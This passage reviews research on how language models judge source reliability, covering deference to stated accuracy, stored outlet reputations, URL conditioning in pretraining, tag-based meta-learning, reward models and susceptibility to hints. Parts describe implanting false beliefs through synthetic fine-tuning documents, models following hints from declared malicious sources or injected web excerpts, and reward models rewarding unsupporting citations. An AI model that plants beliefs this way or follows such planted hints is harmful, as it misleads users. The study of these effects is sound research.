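Stating a source's reliability in the prompt rules out errors in the model's recall of it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models multiple-choice questions in five languages. They then repeated each question with a sentence saying that a source "correct N% of the time" had chosen a wrong option, with N set to 20, 50 or 90. The table shows how often each model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without the sentence.

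| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a source's accuracy should matter. On a question with ten options, a source that is right 90% of the time names a given option with probability 0.90 if that option is correct and about 0.10 / 9 = 0.011 if it is wrong, assuming the source's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options. The likelihood ratio is 81. For the 20% source, it is 0.20 / (0.80 / 9) = 2.25. A reader should therefore follow the first source much more often than the second. Gemma and Claude did, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly distinguished between them.

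GPT-5.4's steadiness is not clearly a strength. The model answered only 46% of the questions correctly without a hint, so a source that was actually right 90% of the time would usually be more reliable than the model's own answer. The measure includes only cases in which the model was right and the source was wrong, so any deference counts as failure.

Calling the source "a subject expert" influenced all four models more than the 90% figure did. Overall, the models switched answers 41.1% of the time when the source was called an expert and 12.5% of the time when it was "most people who saw this question". The models had to answer with a single letter, without extended reasoning, so these rates may not apply to a search agent that reasons before answering.

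Models respond more consistently to a visible track record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed six models a log of river forecasts by two fictional villagers, one of whom was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. On new forecasts, every model gave the better forecaster's claims more credence, by 15 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. Five of the six also favoured that villager's explanations of other natural events in the village, such as a fever caused by goat pens, but hardly favoured the villager's explanations involving spirits. GPT-5 was one of the five, although its updates barely followed the reliability of real news outlets in Learn2Discern. It can evidently use reliability when the evidence for it is in the prompt and relevant to the claim.

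### Relevance and signs of credibility

A web page rarely comes with a record of its accuracy, so a model may judge it by its text instead. An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), collected real web pages that disagreed on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. It showed models one passage for each side and recorded which side the answer took. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

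Adding scientific references to a passage or rewriting it in a more objective tone left its win rate about the same or lowered it. Making the passage more relevant to the question raised its win rate substantially, even when the only change was an opening line saying that the text was about the question. The models' ratings of how convincing a passage was had little relation to its win rate.

The study covers GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models of that period. Wan and colleagues withheld the pages' addresses from the models, so the results show that relevance outweighed signs of credibility in the text, but not that it would outweigh the name of a trusted source.

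### Why a name can decide a choice but barely change a belief

The weak source effects in Learn2Discern seem to conflict with the strong preferences in experiments where models chose between items. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because GPT-4.1-Mini had clear preferences among political news outlets when it chose articles in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, but its source discernment in Learn2Discern was only 0.036. A preference for popular outlets over reliable ones doesn't fully explain it either, because popularity also had little effect on the updates.

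The task probably explains much of the difference. When a model chooses between matching items, it sees two names side by side and has little else to go on. The same is true in *Whose Facts Win?*, where two sources contradict each other about a fictional person. In Learn2Discern, the model already has its own answer and sees only one outlet, and nothing in the basic prompt leads it to compare outlets. How far it moves its answer also depends on how confident it was and how plausible the new number is.

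The SMeL Test supports this explanation because it used the same models and the same kinds of dubious source with and without a rival document. When there was a rival document, o3 ranked the sources, but without one the ranking had almost no effect. Prior knowledge can't explain the difference, because the subjects were invented. However, the single-document task also required the model to decline to answer, which many models seldom do even when they should. Asking for a reliability rating may partly substitute for a rival document, since it also draws attention to the source.

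When a search agent compares ten similar products from different shops, the shops' names can determine which product it chooses. But if only one page answers the question, the agent may repeat that page's claim even if it would rate the site as unreliable when asked.

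## What pretraining teaches a model about sources

The experiments described so far tested finished models, so they can show that a model favours some sources but not how that preference arose. Pretraining is a likely origin and could teach a model three separate things about a source.

A model can learn a source's reputation as a fact. Many pages describe the *National Enquirer* as a tabloid, and a model can learn this the same way it learns that Paris is the capital of France. It can also learn to use a text's source to predict its words. After training on many encyclopaedia entries and forum posts, it predicts different words after an encyclopaedia's address than after a forum's, whether or not it has learned which is more accurate. Finally, a model might learn more from some sources than from others, so that training on a claim in an encyclopaedia changes its later answers more than training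 on the same claim in a forum post.

Reputations and prediction by source can affect how a search agent treats a page it has just opened. Selective learning acts earlier, by shaping what the model already believes when the user asks a question.

### Reputations as stored facts

Liao and Cao, whose screenshots of news articles showed that an outlet's name can outweigh the article's sourcing, also measured the reputations a model has stored. They took six neutral articles on subjects such as railways and coral, displayed each one under the names of eight outlets, and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. Their score compares the model's two possible answers:

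credibility = z(Yes) − z(No)

Here z is a logit, the raw score a model gives a word before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference between the two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds of "Yes" against "No", so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. *The New York Times* scored +6.32, or odds of about 555 to 1 in its favour. The *National Enquirer* scored −4.59, or about 98 to 1 against. Changing the outlet's name therefore moved the score across a range of almost 11 points. The size of the range depends on the wording of the question, but the order of the outlets is stable.

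That order had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news outlets. With only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00, so the true correlation could be much weaker. The model ranked the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of the site's order.

Some of the range may come from page design. Liao and Cao describe the layout as constant, but they gave the four respected outlets a broadsheet layout and the four tabloids a tabloid one. The *Daily Mail* and the *Enquirer* shared a layout and still differed by 6 points, so the name matters.

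The question is also about the source, not the article, and a model that has learned the outlets' reputations should answer it largely from their names. The result is therefore good evidence that the model has stored reputations, but weaker evidence that it would treat a false claim as true because the *Times* had printed it.

To find where the model forms this judgment, the researchers used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. A model processes its input through a stack of layers, 28 in this case. Liao and Cao ran the model on an article under the *Daily Mail*'s name (the donor) and on the same article under the *Enquirer*'s (the recipient). One layer at a time, they replaced the recipient's state at the last token with the donor's and measured how much of the difference in score came with it:

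transfer = (patched score − recipient score) / (donor score − recipient score)

A transfer of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the donor's score. Transfer stayed near zero through about the first 60% of the layers, then jumped to 0.37 at layer 19. Liao and Cao conclude that the judgment forms at layers 19 to 21. InternVL3-8B, from a different model family, showed a similar jump at about the same relative depth.

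They also found a pattern of activity at layer 20 associated with low-credibility outlets, and added it while the model judged respected ones. On poorly sourced articles, this cut the respected outlets' lead over the tabloids by 41%, from 5.79 points to 3.44, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing. The pattern also shifted the scores of seven outlets that the researchers had not used to find it, with 61% of the original effect, so it seems to represent credibility in general. Adding it can therefore weaken the influence of reputation but can't correct the model's view of one newspaper, which limits its use as a remedy.

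Stored reputations grow stronger with scale. In the InternVL family, the range rose from 2.17 log-odds at 2 billion parameters to 4.62 at 8 billion and 12.89 at 14 billion. Across the seven models tested, the larger ones also ranked the outlets more like people do. Other factors matter too, since LLaVA-OneVision-7B had a range of 2.27 while the similarly sized Qwen model had 10.90. Liao and Cao attribute that gap to the pretraining text. But the released models they tested had also been through post-training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two stages.

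### Predicting text by its source

Developers usually discard a page's address before pretraining, so the model sees the article but not the domain, unless the text names the publisher. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested keeping the address. Their method, MeCo, puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document for the first 90% of training. The model is trained to predict only the document, not the address. The last 10% of training uses plain documents so the model also works without addresses.

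A model trained this way does adjust its predictions to the source of the text. Gao and colleagues gave a 1.6-billion-parameter model common-sense questions with different web addresses in front. It answered 54.7% correctly with no address, 60.9% after the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% after 4chan's. The address changed how well the model used the same knowledge, presumably because a correct answer is more likely on a trivia page than in a 4chan thread.

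An invented address, factquizmaster.com, raised accuracy about as much as Fact Monster's address did. The model had no record of the invented site, so it must have responded to the words in the address. Such words are a poor basis for trust, since anyone can register a domain with reassuring words in it.

Models trained without addresses do this less. Adding invented addresses suited to each of ten tests raised a standard model's average score only from 55.7 to 55.8. But putting Wikipedia's address first made its text less toxic, so ordinary pretraining evidently teaches some association between addresses and kinds of writing.

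Addresses also made training more efficient. The 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model matched the average score of a standard model with 33% less data, using 160 billion tokens instead of 240 billion. Gao and colleagues found gains in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. They then replaced each address with a random string, so that the model could tell which documents shared a source but not what the source was called. The average score stayed at 56.7, so the training benefit came from grouping documents by source, not from the sources' reputations.

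Two follow-up studies from the Swiss university EPFL support part of this result. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on pages selected for educational value. With full URLs mixed in throughout training, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. The gain appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 46.9 and 46.7. The researchers couldn't reproduce the benefit of MeCo's schedule, possibly because they used different data and tests.

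*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of label. The table shows average scores on nine tests after 100 billion tokens of training.

| Label before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full URL | 47.7 |
| Domain only | 47.2 |
| Rest of the URL, after the domain | 46.9 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |

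The domain accounts for only part of the benefit, and the rest of the address often describes the topic. The differences are also small. A one-point gain can be equivalent to training on 40% less data, because scores rise slowly late in training.

The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict a document's quality score from the model's internal state. The classifiers were more accurate for the model trained with URLs than for the standard one. URLs thus help a model distinguish good pages from bad ones, at least if "good" means educational. A model can apparently do some of this without URLs too. When every document began with the same five meaningless tokens, the model's attention to those tokens differed between high-quality and low-quality text.

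### Useful text and junk

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for why addresses help. The model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, or it may only organise its training data better, without learning which sources are useful. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found evidence for the first explanation under artificial conditions.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on invented biographies that gave each person's birthday, university, employer and so on. They measured capacity as the number of bits of biographical fact a model stores per parameter. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, a model stored about 1 bit per parameter. The researchers then made the useful biographies one eighth of the training text and filled the rest with junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. Each useful fact still appeared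 100 times, but the model's capacity for those facts fell by as much as a factor of 20.

Putting one special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. When each useful fact appeared 300 times in training, the token removed the loss entirely. Nobody told the model what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that models can detect for themselves which domains are rich in knowledge.

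The junk in this experiment was not false, but a typical person in it appeared less than once during training, so the model had no chance to learn about them. Junk that repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people did no harm. The token therefore marked text whose facts were repeated rather than text that was accurate, and widely copied myths are also repeated on the web.

### A source with a track record

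*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing reliability, because one of its sources gives false information. It fine-tunes pretrained models, mainly the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open-weight model.

The training text replaces the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, and short definitions link each alias to a name. Every definition begins with one of two tags, which are random strings of six characters. Call them tag R (for reliable) and tag U (for unreliable), although the model sees nothing that reveals which is which. The training then has two stages:

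1. The model reads definitions such as "R xyz Cleopatra" and, in separate documents, questions and answers about the same aliases. Answers about an alias defined under tag R are always true of the named person, so xyz turns out to have been a queen. Answers about an alias defined under tag U are always false of the named person. If "U abc Socrates" is the definition, abc turns out to have lived in the UK. Each tag covers about 1,000 people, with five training questions per person.
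2. The model reads definitions of new aliases under both tags, such as "R bgn Darwin" and "U qwe Curie". This stage contains no questions, so nothing in it rewards the model for treating the tags differently.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it matched the alias's definition, whichever tag the definition carried. The model answered more questions correctly about aliases defined under tag R. It had learned to learn more from the source that had been right. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, where *implicit* means that ordinary training produced the effect without any procedure designed for it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same process as inference to an explanation, in which the source's reliability is the hypothesis that explains the answers the model saw.

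The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. It became noticeable in Pythia at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in GPT-Neo, Llama 2 7B and T5-3B.

When each tag's record in the first stage was 95% consistent instead of 100%, the tag still influenced the model more than the evidence did. The model absorbed false definitions under tag R more than true ones under tag U, even though it had seen answers that contradicted the false ones. When the tags were right half the time, the model ignored them. A model could therefore accept an occasional falsehood from a source that is nearly always right.

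#### Why the tag changes what the model learns

The researchers' main explanation concerns gradients. The gradient for a training example shows how its prediction error changes as each of the model's weights changes, and a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the error. A step taken on a definition also changes the error on a related question, by approximately:

change in question error ≈ −η × (g_d · g_q)

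Here η is the size of the step, g_d and g_q are the gradients for the definition and the question, and the dot multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. If both gradients have length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.3, and η is 0.01, the step reduces the question's error by about 0.003. If the similarity is 0, the error stays the same, so the model can learn to recite the definition without getting better at answering questions about the alias.

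According to this explanation, the first stage aligns the gradients of definitions under tag R more closely with those of their questions. Training on a new definition under tag R then also improves the model's answers to questions about it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the alignment on definitions that the model had not yet trained on and found that it was higher under tag R.

They are less sure what causes the alignment. Training on small random batches of examples tends to favour aligned gradients, and implicit meta-learning did weaken as the batches grew. It effectively disappeared when one batch held almost all the data. But performance on everything else fell too, so the test doesn't settle whether small batches cause the alignment.

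One result suggests that an alias's tag matters when the model learns the definition, and that the model doesn't retrieve the tag later to answer questions. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal state during a question, and the classifier failed.

In the second stage, the researchers also included definitions under a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked for the name behind each alias, the model did better on definitions with the unseen tag than on those with tag R. This is unexplained, since the model should have done better on tag R if a good record earned extra trust. It may have learned mostly to discount tag U. But when the researchers combined the two stages into one, the model absorbed more from tag R than from the unseen tag. The safest conclusion is that a model can learn to treat a good source differently from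 a bad one, though it is unclear whether it learns more from a good source than from an unknown one.

"Reliable" in this experiment also means consistent with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a bad source could look reliable if enough other text repeats the same conspiracy theories or misunderstandings. This may help explain why, in experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, an outlet's popularity influenced models more than its reliability did.

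### When the source makes no difference

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that false claims were no easier to implant in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct when credible institutions appeared to support them. If models learn more from credible sources, that support should have helped. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks and defended it when challenged.

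The researchers had Claude rewrite the documents in four ways to vary their credibility. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility. The model believed the claim to about the same degree in all three cases. The fourth version replaced technical terms with everyday language, which lowered belief on some of the tests.

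The effect of technical language is hard to interpret because the rewriting often made the documents more generic, which could itself have weakened them. The drop was also clearest on a test that uses highly technical text, which would put a model trained on everyday language at a disadvantage. Whether the documents stated the false claim directly and agreed with one another mattered much more than technical language.

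*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on documents about a false claim come to believe it even when the documents explicitly flag it as false. According to a news story about the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the beliefs persisted when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. One claim concerned the singer Ed Sheeran and the 2024 Olympic 100 metres. Models trained to disbelieve it still expected Sheeran to beat a 12-second runner by a massive margin.

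These findings might be compatible with implicit meta-learning. In the tag experiment, the model saw whether about 1,000 people's definitions under each tag were right. Slocum and colleagues' documents gave the model no new evidence that famous institutions are right more often than invented ones, so any difference had to come from what it had learned before. Pretraining may not have taught this strongly enough, because web text rarely attaches a consistent label to a source and then shows whether its claims were true.

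The amount of text may also matter. The set had 40,000 documents supporting one claim and none disputing it, which may have left little room for the sources' credibility to affect the model's belief. Slocum and colleagues found that belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A more sensitive test would compare credible and dubious sources in that range, with documents on both sides.

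Another possible explanation is that models respond more to a text's publisher than to the institutions it mentions. Slocum and colleagues changed the institutions mentioned, and Liao and Cao found that citing an authority in an article had almost no effect on its credibility score. But this can't explain why beliefs persisted when the documents themselves seemed to come from a conspiracy site.

No published experiment has shown that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) learns selectively from reliable sources during pretraining. The tag experiments used artificial data and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The URL experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and measured general test scores, not whether the models treated claims from particular sources as true. Slocum and colleagues used a larger model but only fine-tuned it. A direct test would insert new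 claims into the pretraining data under the names of different real sites, in equal numbers, and measure which claims the model treated as true. Few people outside the leading companies could run this test on a frontier model.

### How data filtering builds in a ranking

Developers also influence how a model judges sources by choosing its training data. Most pretraining datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from which developers remove duplicates and poor text. Gao and colleagues describe how many developers use a simple statistical model to select pages that resemble those of a trusted site such as Wikipedia, a practice that dates back at least to GPT-3 in 2020. Others have a language model rate how educational each page is.

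FineWeb-Edu, the collection used in both EPFL studies, is an example of the second method. Its creators had a Llama 3 model rate more than 400,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a model that needs much less compute to imitate those ratings, applied it to the remaining pages, and kept pages with a rounded score of at least 3. One language model's ratings therefore shaped the training data of every model trained on FineWeb-Edu.

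A filter like this can favour some sites over others without a list of approved sites. Suppose it keeps 90% of a health agency's pages and 10% of a patient forum's. The agency's share of the text rises ninefold relative to the forum's, even though the filter hasn't checked any medical claims. It can keep a confident, well-organised page that is wrong and discard a badly spelled forum post that is correct.

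Even after filtering, a small share of sites supplies most of the text. In the DCLM collection that Gao and colleagues used, the top 0.2% of domains accounted for 42% of the text and the top 2% for 65%. Developers can also show the model some sites' pages more often than others. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments without junk data, models stored about twice as many bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training instead of 100. Repeating Wikipedia several times should therefore strengthen what a model learns from it, including which newspapers its articles describe as respected, partisan or discredited.

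If companies filter by similar standards, that could help explain why their models rank sources so similarly. Filtering could also favour established institutions, whose pages tend to be formal and explanatory. Both explanations are plausible but untested. The studies of filtering and URL labels measured test scores, and the studies of source preference examined finished models without varying their training text. Testing either explanation would require training otherwise identical models on differently filtered text and comparing which sources they prefer.

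## What human feedback and reinforcement learning add

A model's source preferences can come from pretraining, but post-training can also create them if the scores that guide it depend on which sources an answer cites.

These scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person or another AI model would prefer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the usual design, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

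P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose two answers about vitamin D have the same text, but one cites a health agency and the other a forum. If raters choose the first 73% of the time, the reward model fits their choices by scoring that answer one point higher. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to cite health agencies. This requires that the raters see the sources and that the reward model's input includes them. Reward models can also give higher scores for features unrelated to accuracy, such as length, bold text and exclamation marks.

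### What the first web-browsing models learned to cite

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search with Bing, quote passages and write an answer from them. The models first imitated about 6,000 human demonstrations. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. Each answer had references that gave the title and domain of the pages it quoted.

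Before choosing the better answer, the contractors were to rate how trustworthy each answer's references were and how well they supported each claim, though most of these steps were usually optional. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or it was common knowledge. The contractors did not have to research the facts themselves, so their opinion of the sources mattered a good deal.

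However, Nakano and colleagues used only the final verdict for training. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not make it significantly more accurate. A contractor's distrust of a site could therefore affect the model only by changing which answer the contractor preferred, and that choice also depended on usefulness and coherence. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data, so a few people's views on sources could have had a large influence.

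The best version generated 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest reward. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. It also gave more truthful answers than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers believe its answers were more truthful because Bing's filtering and their own instructions encouraged it to use reliable sources. It still sometimes quoted very unreliable ones, and one answer included the claim that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

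When OpenAI announced the work, it said that deciding what makes a source reliable is a difficult judgment call and that the model had not picked up much of the nuance. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their method rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the overall evidence.

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), gave raters much less opportunity to judge sources. Raters saw an answer, a supporting quotation and the page's title, but not its address. DeepMind told them to use no outside information and to "assume that Wikipedia is always correct". They judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to support it. The system passed Google's results to the model whatever site they came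 from. The raters' feedback could teach the model to quote well, but little about which sites to trust.

On TruthfulQA, raters judged 59.3% of answers from one version of GopherCite to be both plausible and supported, but only 22.4% to be truthful. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues considered using a list of trusted sites but rejected it as a complete solution, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every topic.

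### What users vote for

Later systems collected preferences from ordinary users as well as trained raters. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) published 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, gathered over seven weeks from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Two anonymous search models answered each user, who could then vote for the better response.

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how features of an answer were related to its chance of winning. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of a win per unit of difference between the two answers on a normalised scale.

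| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Longer answer | 0.334 |
| More citations | 0.209 |
| Cites technology and coding sites | 0.073 |
| Cites community sites and blogs | 0.061 |
| Cites social media | 0.057 |
| Cites Wikipedia | −0.071 |

If two answers would otherwise be equally likely to win, a one-unit advantage in citations raises an answer's chance from 50% to about 55%. A one-unit increase in the Wikipedia measure lowers it to about 48%. Votes were therefore much less strongly associated with the type of source than with the number of citations.

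The Wikipedia result does not necessarily mean that users distrust Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the cited articles were often too broad for the question or too static to cover recent events. In one example about sports news, the winning answer cited a news outlet's more up-to-date sports section.

Users also seemed to favor answers with citations that did not support them. The researchers took about 100 conversations from each of eight request categories and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each claim with the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to reward an agent for adding citations, whether or not they support its claims.

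The votes show only correlations, and answers with more citations may also be better researched. The votes also come from one kind of user. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), human judges preferred fewer but more diverse citations for scientific questions. What an agent learns about citing could therefore depend on who gives the feedback and on which questions.

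### AI graders and signs of authority

When a language model rather than a person compares the answers, its biases affect the reward. One is authority bias, which *BiasScope* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on prestigious sources, or on phrases such as "experts believe", while disregarding accuracy and logic.

The evidence that AI graders have this bias is mixed. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added genuine references to answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. The references did not produce the expected advantage, and the judge often marked answers down for references it judged unnecessary. Hou and colleagues, by contrast, found that some AI judges had stronger preferences about citations than people did. These models could not see the cited sources, so they could reward a citation for its appearance without being able to tell whether the source supported the claim.

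*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tested source choice more closely by changing the information about papers' prestige while keeping their content the same. Swapping this information between high- and low-prestige papers changed 39.2% of the models' recommendations, but only 40.9% of those changes favoured the paper with more apparent authority. The swap therefore shows that models react to the information, not that they follow prestige. Inflating one paper's prestige gave clearer evidence of a preference for prestige. It changed 21.7% of recommendations, and 68.2% of those changes favoured higher authority, so about 15% of all recommendations moved towards authority and 7% moved away from it.

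The presence of a citation can also matter more than its prestige. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on 220,564 prompts, with real and fabricated citations attached to true and false claims. Both kinds of citation increased the models' hallucination rates compared with no citation, but the prestige of the journal or conference had a negligible effect. These last two experiments tested how models recommend and answer. If a developer used a model with the same weaknesses as a grader, it could pass them on to the agent being trained, but neither experiment trained an agent on such grades.

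### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

A reward can also teach a model to go along with whatever someone suggests. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* with three small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, they chose 800 multiple-choice questions and picked one option in each question as the target, whether or not it was correct. They then added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or attributed the same opinion to "my friend" or "my dog".

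The models reasoned in writing before they answered. The researchers ran each prompt 500 times for Qwen and Gemma and 200 times for SmolLM3, and counted how often the model chose the target. They measured the hint's effect as a change in log-odds:

Δ = ln(p_hint / (1 − p_hint)) − ln(p_no hint / (1 − p_no hint))

The professor's hint shifted the target's log-odds by an average of 3.86 in Qwen and 3.42 in Gemma. The dog's hint shifted them more than half as much, by 2.40 and 2.08, and in one response Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The friend's hint had almost the same effect as the dog's.

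The average shift was roughly the same whether the model initially gave the target a probability of 10% or 90%. The hint also barely changed the proportions among the other options. Suppose a model gives options A to D probabilities of 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%, and the dog suggests A. A shift of 2.40 multiplies the odds of A by e^2.40, or about 11, so the probabilities become 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. B, C and D stay in the ratio 4:3:2. Guo and colleagues call this pattern an exponential tilt. Across the three models, it accounted for 95% to 99% of the difference between the distributions with and without a hint, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

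Individual questions varied a lot around the average, but a question that was sensitive to one source was usually sensitive to the others. The correlation between the dog's and the friend's effects was 0.86 in Qwen, 0.89 in Gemma and 0.78 in SmolLM3. The researchers therefore split the shift into two parts:

Δ = α (strength of the source) + η (susceptibility of the question and target)

For a given question, this formula predicted the response to the third source from the responses to the other two. Its prediction error was three to four times smaller than that of predictions based on the source's average strength alone.

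### Sources declared worthless or malicious

Guo and colleagues then told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was. The prompt described a predictor that was correct with probability r and otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. Bayes' rule says that its prediction should shift the target's log-odds by:

Δ_Bayes = ln(3r / (1 − r))

At 25%, the predictor is no better than chance, so it should have no effect. Below 25%, its choice of an option is evidence against that option. The table compares this standard with the average shifts.

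| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 5% | −1.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 1.9 | 4.0 |

Qwen responded almost exactly as it should have to the 95% predictor, but it also moved strongly towards the choices of a predictor that was never correct. Gemma hardly distinguished between good and bad predictors. Both models could move away from an option when told directly that it was wrong. When the hint was that a professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. Both failed when they had to infer from a source's poor record that its advice was worthless.

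Even when a suggestion came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", it moved both models towards the suggested answer by an average of 0.44, enough to raise a probability of 50% to about 61%. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes treated the suggestion as an instruction and sometimes rejected it because of the source's intent.

A model's sensitivity to harmless hints can also help predict which questions a malicious hint will work on. When the target answer was wrong, the malicious hint raised Qwen's probability of choosing it by about 6 percentage points on randomly selected questions, and by 19 points on the 20% of questions most sensitive to the friend's harmless hint.

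In the version closest to web search, the researchers put the hint inside an excerpt from an external question-and-answer page. The professor's opinion shifted Qwen's log-odds by 3.7, and the dog's opinion shifted them by 2.0. A warning that the excerpt was untrusted reduced these shifts to 1.7 and 1.0. Gemma's shifts also remained positive with the warning.

Larger models may do better. In Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 followed a source far more often when the prompt called it reliable. The two experiments used different prompts and measures, so model size may not be the only reason for the difference.

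### How a reward produces the tilt

Reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. Nakano and colleagues used such a penalty in WebGPT to keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Suppose a developer gives a reward R whenever the model picks the hinted option i. If π₀ is the model's distribution over answers before this training and π its new distribution, training tries to maximise:

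R × π(i) − β × Σ π(j) ln(π(j) / π₀(j))

The sum over all options j is the KL divergence between the new and old distributions, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another cannot improve the total. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for the hinted option i and any other option j:

R − β ln(π(i) / π₀(i)) = −β ln(π(j) / π₀(j))

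Dividing by β and rearranging gives:

π(i) / π(j) = e^(R/β) × π₀(i) / π₀(j)

Training with a reward R for agreeing with the hint multiplies the odds of the hinted option by e^(R/β), which raises its log-odds by R/β, and leaves the ratios between the other options unchanged. With R = 1 and β = 0.6, the log-odds rise by 1.67 and the odds are multiplied by about 5.3. The formula does not include the source's reliability, so a reward for agreeing with any source raises the log-odds by the same amount whether the hint comes from a professor or a dog.

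This result compares the model before and after training on the same hinted prompt. The experiments with the professor and the dog compare prompts with and without a hint in one finished model. To connect the two, Guo and colleagues split the finished model's shift into three changes in the target's log-odds:

- A is the effect of adding the hint before the reward training.
- B is the effect of the reward training on the prompt with the hint.
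- C is the effect of the reward training on the prompt without the hint.

The hint's final effect on the log-odds is Δ = A + B − C, where A is its effect before training, B is the increase from training when the hint is present, and C is the increase from training when it is absent. For example, if A is 1, B is 1.67 and C is 0.3, the final shift is 1 + 1.67 − 0.3 = 2.37. C can be nonzero because training on hinted prompts changes weights that the model also uses for questions without hints.

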